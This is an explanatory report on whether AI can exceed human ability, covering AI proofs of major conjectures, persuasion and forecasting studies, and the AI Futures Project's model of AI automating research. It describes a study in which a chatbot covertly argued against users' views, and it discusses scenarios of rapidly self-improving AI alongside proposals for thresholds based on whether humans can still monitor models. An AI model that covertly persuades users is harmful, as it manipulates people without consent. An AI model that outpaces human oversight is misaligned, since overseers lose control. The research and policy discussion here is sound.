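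This time a person guided the work. In a note quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge writes that he had the two of them combine two quite different ideas that worked in a simplified setting, and that he found the right situation in which to imitate that approach. From there, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". He says that tens of Claude's contributions amazed him, and he describes one. The proof derives from an argument by the mathematician Sergei Stepanov, which settles a similar question in another setting and depends on counting how many times a function vanishes at a point. This count has no obvious equivalent for whole numbers, and Claude proposed replacing it with a long chain of transformations, whose length grows with the square root of the range of numbers under study.

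The proof therefore builds on human ideas, and a first-rate specialist chose its direction. But if Alpöge's account is accurate, the steps he found hardest to imagine came from Claude. He is not neutral, since he works for the company that makes Claude, though he also gave up some credit for the proof by attributing those steps to it.

The AI proof of the Riemann Hypothesis was so long that at first it seemed it might require a superhuman memory. Landymore's *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that a version in ordinary mathematical writing would run to about 60,000 pages, though Alpöge bets that most of it is unnecessary. Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026) then confirmed a version with only 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original. People could study a proof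 of that length, though it would be hard work.

De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, object that a real proof must be intelligible and give people insight. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) quotes a related complaint from the mathematician Kevin Buzzard: "we don't even know why the theorem is true". These are good reasons for mathematicians to want a better proof, but they don't support the claim that human data caps what AI can do. That claim is about what AI can find, whether or not people can learn from it, just as a chess program's move can win the game even if nobody understands it.

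### The Unique Games Conjecture

The Unique Games Conjecture was among the central open problems in theoretical computer science. It concerns puzzles in which each rule links two variables so that the value of one fixes the value of the other. It is easy to tell whether all the rules can hold at once. You pick a value for one variable, follow the consequences, and try the next value if you reach a contradiction. But in 2002 Subhash Khot conjectured that, when the variables have enough possible values, it is NP-hard (at least as hard as every problem in NP) to tell a puzzle in which 99% of the rules can hold from one in which no more than 1% can.

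Many other limits follow from the conjecture. For example, computer scientists have a method for splitting a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them, and it always achieves at least 87.8% of the best possible result. If the conjecture is true, guaranteeing anything better is NP-hard. In 2018 Khot, Dor Minzer and Muli Safra proved a weaker version, but no one managed to prove the full conjecture.

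In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the conjecture, with a version in Lean. According to Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. Her judgement carries more weight than Alpöge's praise of Claude, because she knew the earlier attempts well and was judging somebody else's work.

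The proof came out with hundreds of other AI-generated results. People are unlikely to have steered each of those as closely as Alpöge steered his, but a large batch raises a selection problem. If an AI system attempts thousands of open problems, the ones it solves may be those that suit it. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky's answer that the Riemann hypothesis was the problem people had most often named *in advance* as a warning sign of dangerously capable AI, so it wasn't picked because AI had solved it.

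### Better thinking, or more of it?

The philosopher Margaret Boden distinguished three kinds of creativity: combining familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways, exploring an existing way of thinking, and creating a new one. Genewein and colleagues argue that AI's achievements so far belong mostly to the first two. The Riemann proof seems to fit that description, since it combines Stepanov's argument with other known ideas. The Unique Games proof is harder to classify because its new construction goes beyond recombination, but it still answers a question that people had asked in their own terms.

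| Result | What speed, memory or copies might explain | Evidence of better thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros on the line (August) | 650 failed ideas and 60 helpers | Little human guidance |
| Unique Games Conjecture (October) | Attempts on a very large number of problems | A specialist's view that the construction is completely new |
| Riemann hypothesis (November) | Broad knowledge and very fast working | Steps that surprised the specialist who was guiding the work |

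A mathematician who spent a week on each of Claude's 650 failed ideas would need twelve and a half years. Suppose the equivalent of 100 mathematicians had worked full-time on the Riemann hypothesis itself for 150 years, or 15,000 person-years. Alpöge's timeline runs from 6 October, when OpenAI announced a result related to Stepanov's method, to 16 November. To fit 15,000 person-years into those 41 days, a thousand copies would each have to think about 134 times as fast as a person. A large AI company could plausibly supply that much computing. So Claude's ideas may have been no better than those of good mathematicians, and it may only have had many more of them.

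Whether the extra ability came from quality or quantity hardly matters for the plateau claim. A system trained largely on human work solved a problem that the best specialists had failed to solve, so progress in mathematics did not stall at the human level. The strict form of the human-data cap is therefore false for mathematics, though a looser form could be true in fields without a reliable way to check answers.

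Whether people could eventually have found a proof themselves matters much more for a hard ceiling on the quality of thought. A proof they might have found with another century of work shows only that the ceiling is above what they had managed by 2026. Alessandro Masullo was already attempting the Riemann hypothesis and had a 940-page manuscript, though he said it was far from ready and had many problems.

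In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sixteen months later, AI had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Chess programs took about 49 years to cross the range of human ability, so this suggests that the distance from a brilliant teenager to the top of mathematics is short for current methods. But computing power and training methods improved quickly over those months, so the time reflects the pace of investment as well as the width of the range.

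The proofs are poor evidence against the limited-effect claim. In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), the mathematician Kit Yates predicts that people will remember the proof as the moment when AI overtook them in arguably the hardest kind of mental work. He also says that it will probably not change many people's lives. Mathematicians had already derived hundreds of results by assuming the hypothesis, and the proof has now secured those results.

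### Persuasion and forecasting

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would have little advantage over trained people in forecasting and in persuading people to act against their own interests. In this report's terms, they predicted very little headroom, suggesting that the limit in such tasks comes largely from chance and from other people, which extra intelligence cannot remove.

For persuasion, the prediction looks wrong or at least too confident. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Donations only partly test the clause about acting against one's interests, because many people are glad to have given even though it costs them money. The finding still shows that it is possible to be considerably more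 persuasive than people who persuade others for a living.

The advantage could come from memory and speed rather than a better understanding of people, and the charity would receive the same amount either way. A canvasser has to think of a relevant fact in the middle of a conversation, while a language model can produce one for almost any objection within seconds.

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (November 2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested covert persuasion on 3,160 people, using a chatbot that argued against its users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for a single openly persuasive conversation. The 21-point effect supports Hackenburg and colleagues. The small effect of covert persuasion supports Narayanan and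 Kapoor's broader view that what AI can do in an experiment may differ greatly from what it does in everyday use. People keep some control over their views if AI can change them only in conversations they have agreed to.

Forecasting has a ceiling that is easier to describe. Forecasters use the Brier score, the squared gap between the probability someone gave and what happened, counted as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. If an event really has a 70% chance, even a perfect forecaster who says 70% will score

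0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21

on average, and no amount of intelligence can improve on that unless it finds information that makes the event less uncertain.

In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute compared language models with superforecasters, people who have unusually good records of prediction. On its ForecastBench test, where lower scores are better, the superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best model 0.101. These are about the scores someone would get by always being 28 and 32 percentage points away from the outcome, respectively. By the institute's trend line, models would match the superforecasters around the end of 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted that AI would not be much better than trained people. The forecasting scores were consistent with that prediction, and equality would be too.

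Human forecasters and Claude both badly misjudged how soon the Riemann hypothesis would be proved. Mowshowitz reports that a week before the proof, the prediction site Metaculus forecast it for 2035, and in July the forecast had been in the 2040s. When someone asked Claude for the chance of success within a 40-day window, it answered 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. It overlooked the possibility that the person was asking because the proof already existed. A single question can't rank forecasters, but this one does show that great mathematical ability doesn't guarantee good judgement about the field.

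### Questions that are easy for people

Google researchers looked for such gaps. *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026), by Kelly and colleagues (not the technology writer Kevin Kelly), consists of 544 questions that people find easy, built from ones that some model had already got wrong. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. They averaged 86% when they had to answer correctly on every repeated try and every slightly different version of a question.

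Those two figures are closer than they look. If a model is right 97% of the time and its mistakes are random, it will get five tries in a row right 0.97⁵ of the time, which is also 86%. Taking the most common of five answers would remove most of these random mistakes, making the same model right more than 99.9% of the time. It would not remove systematic mistakes, just as it did not remove the shared trap in chess.

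Errors in visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with pictures than with text. This suggests that many of the mistakes are systematic. A model that misreads a diagram can reason for an hour and still be working from the wrong facts. More speed and more copies wouldn't help much either if every copy misreads the diagram the same way.

Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks measure a model's best performance and hide its worst. The same is true of AI's mathematical record. Claude had to succeed only once to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and a checker could discard every failed attempt. An AI system that drives a lorry or runs a hospital ward has to avoid serious mistakes thousands of times in a row. At 99.9% reliability per decision, it would make 1,000 decisions without a mistake only 37% of the time.

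This fits Chilson and Schwitzgebel's expectation that even very capable AI will fail at things people find obvious. But the weaknesses don't show that progress will plateau, because nearly every adult can do the tasks involved, and the models have only a few percentage points left to gain on them.

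## Forecasts and surveys that use the human range as a measure

No test exists for minds far more capable than the best people, so forecasters who want to predict such minds need another way to measure ability. The AI Futures Project, a research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, uses the gap between a typical professional and the best one. It tries to predict when AI will surpass the best professional by twice that gap.

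The group became known for AI 2027, an April 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research and then improves very quickly. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced the calculations behind that scenario. Its milestones include:

- **Superhuman AI researcher:** as good as the best human researcher at a leading AI company, so that the company no longer needs human researchers.
- **Superintelligent AI researcher:** ahead of that best researcher by twice the gap between the best and the typical researcher.
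- **Artificial superintelligence:** ahead of the best humans by twice the gap between them and the typical professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. The typical professional here is imaginary, the median person if everyone who took the SAT had trained for the job.

### Placing a machine on the human scale

The skill that matters most in the model after AI has automated coding is "research taste", which means choosing good research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. The modellers convert an AI system's taste into standard deviations (SDs) in three steps:

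1. Imagine drawing an unlimited number of researchers from whatever process produced the company's staff, as if from parallel Earths.
2. Work out what percentage of them the AI system would beat.
3. Use the bell curve to turn that percentage into SDs. Beating 50% is 0 SD, and beating 99.9% is 3.1 SD.

The model puts the best researcher at 3.1 SD, so a superintelligent AI researcher is at 3.1 + 2 × 3.1 = 9.3 SD.

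The model also requires an estimate of how much more research a higher position brings. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which gives the August parameters, Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland estimate that the best researcher gets four times as much from each experiment as the typical one. A third forecaster, Brendan Halstead, estimates 4.35 times. The model assumes that each SD *multiplies* taste by the same factor, about 1.57 if the best researcher's advantage is fourfold. The last column below shows the results if each SD *added* the same amount instead.

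| Position | SD above the typical researcher | Taste if SDs multiply | Taste if SDs add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical researcher | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Best researcher | 3.1 | 4 | 4 |
| One gap further | 6.2 | 16 | 7 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 9.3 | 64 | 10 |

The two columns have the same values for both human researchers. But the superintelligent researcher has 16 times the taste of the best human in the first column and only 2.5 times in the second.

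### A race between taste and difficulty

After AI passes the best researchers, the pace of progress depends on how quickly good ideas become harder to find and how quickly AI's research taste improves. With the median values from December 2025, each time developers double the efficiency of their software, the next doubling takes 24% more research effort. But better software also improves AI's taste, so each experiment achieves more. Progress accelerates, even without extra computers, if taste improves by more than 24% per doubling, and slows down if it improves by less.

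In the December median case, taste improved by only 19%. If taste were the only thing improving, each doubling of research speed would therefore take 20% longer than the one before. In 38% of the simulations, the doublings got faster. The calculations for AI 2027 had assumed each doubling would take about 70% as long as the last. The new estimate is lower mainly because the modellers now base the growth of taste on how quickly AI has moved through the human range on past measures.

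The next table scales the December figure to the August parameters, leaving everything else in the model unchanged. The slope is how many standard deviations of taste AI gains from a fixed amount of progress.

| Forecaster | Best researcher compared with typical | Slope | Gain in taste per doubling of software efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, before August | 3.7 times | 2.1 | 19% |
| Lifland, August | 4 times | 2.3 | 22% |
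| Halstead, August | 4.35 times | 2.69 | 28% |
| Kokotajlo, August | 4 times | 3 | 30% |

Lifland's estimates are just below the 24% threshold, and his colleagues' are above it. His would also be above it if he thought the best researchers were 4.6 times as good as typical ones instead of 4 times. So a small disagreement about how much people differ can change whether the model predicts acceleration.

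METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, avoids this problem in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) by not treating taste as a separate skill. It therefore presents the model as a forecast of when AI will automate research, not of how quickly superintelligence would follow.

### Changing the headroom

To see how much the forecast depends on headroom, suppose an AI system has just matched the best human researcher and software efficiency is doubling every month. Computing power stays fixed. Taste grows at Lifland's August rate until it reaches a ceiling, while ideas keep getting harder to find.

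| Highest possible taste, compared with the best human | Time for software to become a million times more efficient |
|---|---|
| The same | 29 years |
| 2 times | 15 years |
| 4 times | 7.6 years |
| 16 times | 2.7 years |
| 53 times or more | 2 years |

The full model includes growing computing power, a gradual limit on taste, and delays for training new models, so these times illustrate the effect of headroom and are not forecasts. With a ceiling below 16 times the best human, a superintelligent AI researcher in the group's sense could never exist. Above 53 times, the height of the ceiling makes no difference, because taste would not reach it by the time software was a million times more efficient.

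In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden consider thousandfold and millionfold increases in effective compute, which combines computing power with software efficiency. Effective compute has grown roughly tenfold a year, so they equate a thousandfold increase with three years of progress and a millionfold increase with six. They quote an estimate by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt that a millionfold increase might take an AI company from 30,000 AI systems at the level of top experts, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, to 30 million that think 120 times as fast. Each of the 30 million would be ahead of the top human expert by about three times the gap between the top expert and the median one.

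Lifland's August numbers give nearly the same result. A millionfold improvement would put AI 2.9 gaps beyond the best researcher. If software reached its limit after a thousandfold improvement, AI would get only 1.4 gaps ahead, fewer than the two that the AI Futures Project requires.

This agreement is weaker support than it seems, because the forecasters influence one another. Kokotajlo, for instance, says he partly defers to Lifland and Greenblatt on how fast AI is speeding up coding. Davidson and Houlden call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation. In their example, most of the extra research capacity comes from a combined 4,000-fold increase in the number of systems and their speed.

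### What does 9.3 standard deviations mean?

On the bell curve, about 1 person in 10²⁰ is more than 9.3 SD above average, or one person in a population a billion times larger than everyone ever born. Nobody has observed such a researcher, so nobody knows what one could do. One researcher who had discussed the model with two of its authors had no idea whether someone 9 SD above the median would find ideas 50 times better, as the model then implied.

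Another critic complained that this is not how standard deviations work. If people run at 5 metres per second on average with an SD of 1, someone 9 SD above average runs at 14 metres per second, because each SD adds the same amount. A defender answered that the modellers are free to define a scale through ranks. They are, but this doesn't show that taste keeps multiplying along that scale.

The imaginary parallel Earths cause a further problem if human ability has an upper limit. The robot Tiangong Ultra ran 100 metres faster than the estimated limit for men. If that limit is right, the robot would beat every runner from any number of Earths. Beating 100% of a population corresponds to an infinite number of SDs on the bell curve, so this robot and one twice as fast would get the same score. An AI system slightly better than any possible human researcher would also get an infinite score.

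One of the modellers replied to the first criticism with survey results. The respondents' estimates suggested that taste grows by about the same factor per SD near the top of the profession as over the whole upper half. This supports multiplying rather than adding, at least within the human range. But only 12 people responded, and the modeller advised treating the result with great caution. The modeller also pointed out that the model limits taste, so growth in practice is slower than exponential.

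The top of the range is hard to estimate. A company with 1,000 researchers has about one person at the 99.9th percentile, and colleagues may credit that person with results that came from luck or a large team. If the fourfold advantage instead belongs to the best of 100 researchers, who would be at about 2.3 SD, each SD would correspond to a larger advantage. Lifland's gain in taste per doubling would then rise from 22% to 30%, which is enough for acceleration.

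Researchers have begun to measure taste directly, with mixed results. According to the August update, preliminary work by P-Zero Research found that the model Opus 5 matched human experts on tasks with checkable answers. Anthropic tested whether models could pick which of two AI safety research proposals human judges preferred. Its model Fable 5 chose the preferred proposal 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers and 50% for guessing. A test like Anthropic's can show AI catching up with people but can't measure how far it has surpassed them, because a mind with much better taste than the human judges would sometimes disagree with them and be marked wrong.

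### How the forecasts have changed

The AI Futures Project's forecast dates have moved a great deal. The model behind AI 2027 predicted a superhuman coder, an earlier milestone, in 2027 or 2028, and the December 2025 model moved this to around 2032. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues predicted that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will exist before 2028.

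The main reason was an estimate by METR that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, mostly because of AI. Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given a less than 4% chance of such a speed-up by November. The model had underestimated how soon this would happen, but they could not say with any confidence which of its assumptions was wrong.

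None of these forecasts is independent evidence that AI can exceed the human range, because the modellers assume that it can. If AI matches the best researchers in 2027, that will count against a plateau below their level, but it won't show whether 9.3 SD is possible.

### What AI researchers expect

Surveys of AI researchers give much later dates than the AI Futures Project does. In 2023 AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. According to the AI Futures Project, the median forecast was 2047 for unaided machines outperforming humans at every possible task, but 2116 for all human occupations becoming fully automatable. These dates are 69 years apart even though the two milestones are almost the same, since a machine that is better at every task could do every job. Answers also changed a lot depending on whether respondents were asked for the probability of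 a milestone by a given year or the year by which it would reach a given probability.

AI Impacts asked more directly about the room above human ability in its 2022 survey, which had 738 respondents. It told them to assume that machines would at some point do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, then asked for the chance that machines would be "vastly better than humans at all professions" within two years of that point and within thirty. The median answers were 10% and 60%.

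Anyone who answers 60% must think it at least 60% likely that such machines are possible, so most respondents apparently rejected a ceiling just above human ability. But the survey did not define "vastly", and respondents may have had speed and numbers in mind as much as better thinking.

The survey took place before the release of ChatGPT, when nobody had seen a machine surpass people across all professions, so the answers are best read as informed priors. They show that belief in a high ceiling is not eccentric in the field, but they add little to the arguments behind them. A newer survey could be more informative about a plateau, because researchers have now seen AI surpass the best people in parts of mathematics.

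### Human ability as a deliberate limit

Companies could also make human ability a limit on AI by agreeing not to go too far beyond it. In *Does intelligence need a hard cap?*, Newton (2026) reports that several speakers at The Curve, an AI conference in Berkeley in October 2026, thought it might be necessary to restrict how intelligent future systems become. Strict limits could amount to a ban on superhuman AI.

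On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman publicly proposed limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people" in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that AI companies would agree on a series of thresholds and would have to show that their safeguards were good enough before passing each one. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and as people became more capable.

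The proposal makes sense only if models could exceed human ability, since otherwise there would be nothing to forbid. It also requires a way to measure how far a model exceeds human ability. OpenAI suggests perplexity, which its chief scientist had recommended eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026).

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. A perplexity of 8 means the model is on average as uncertain as someone guessing the roll of an eight-sided die. A lower perplexity is better. OpenAI calls the measure its "closest approximation of model IQ".

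In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Mowshowitz welcomes the publication of OpenAI's scores but sees two obvious problems. One is that scores depend partly on how a developer divides text into tokens. Suppose two equally good models each have a total uncertainty of 2,400 bits about the same article. If one divides the article into 1,200 tokens, it has 2 bits of uncertainty per token and a perplexity of 4, while if the other uses 800 longer tokens, it has 3 bits per token and a perplexity of 8. Regulators could correct for this by measuring uncertainty per character, but differences in training data would still make companies hard to compare.

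The other problem is that perplexity covers only the first stage of training. OpenAI's scores differ little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. During that time, later stages of training taught models to reason through problems, and an OpenAI model reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A limit on perplexity would have missed almost all of this progress. It also would not by itself restrict how many copies of a model a company runs or how fast they think, although Newton mentions limits on computing power and copies as another option.

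Perplexity is an especially poor way to compare AI with people. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found in 2022 that people were worse at predicting the next token than even small language models. By this measure, AI passed people long before it could do most of their work. Regulators would therefore have to work out which perplexity corresponds to which abilities. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky as saying that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted where on OpenAI's scale particular capabilities would appear.

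Brock's objection that nobody has shown intelligence to be a quantity weakens a forecast more than it weakens a regulatory limit. A forecaster who predicts twice the human gap needs to know how large the steps on the scale are. A regulator needs only a reliable ranking to tell whether a model is above or below a threshold.

OpenAI says the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Developers could test this without any unit of intelligence, by planting known violations in a model's work and counting how many the human monitors catch. OpenAI does not say where the first threshold should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.
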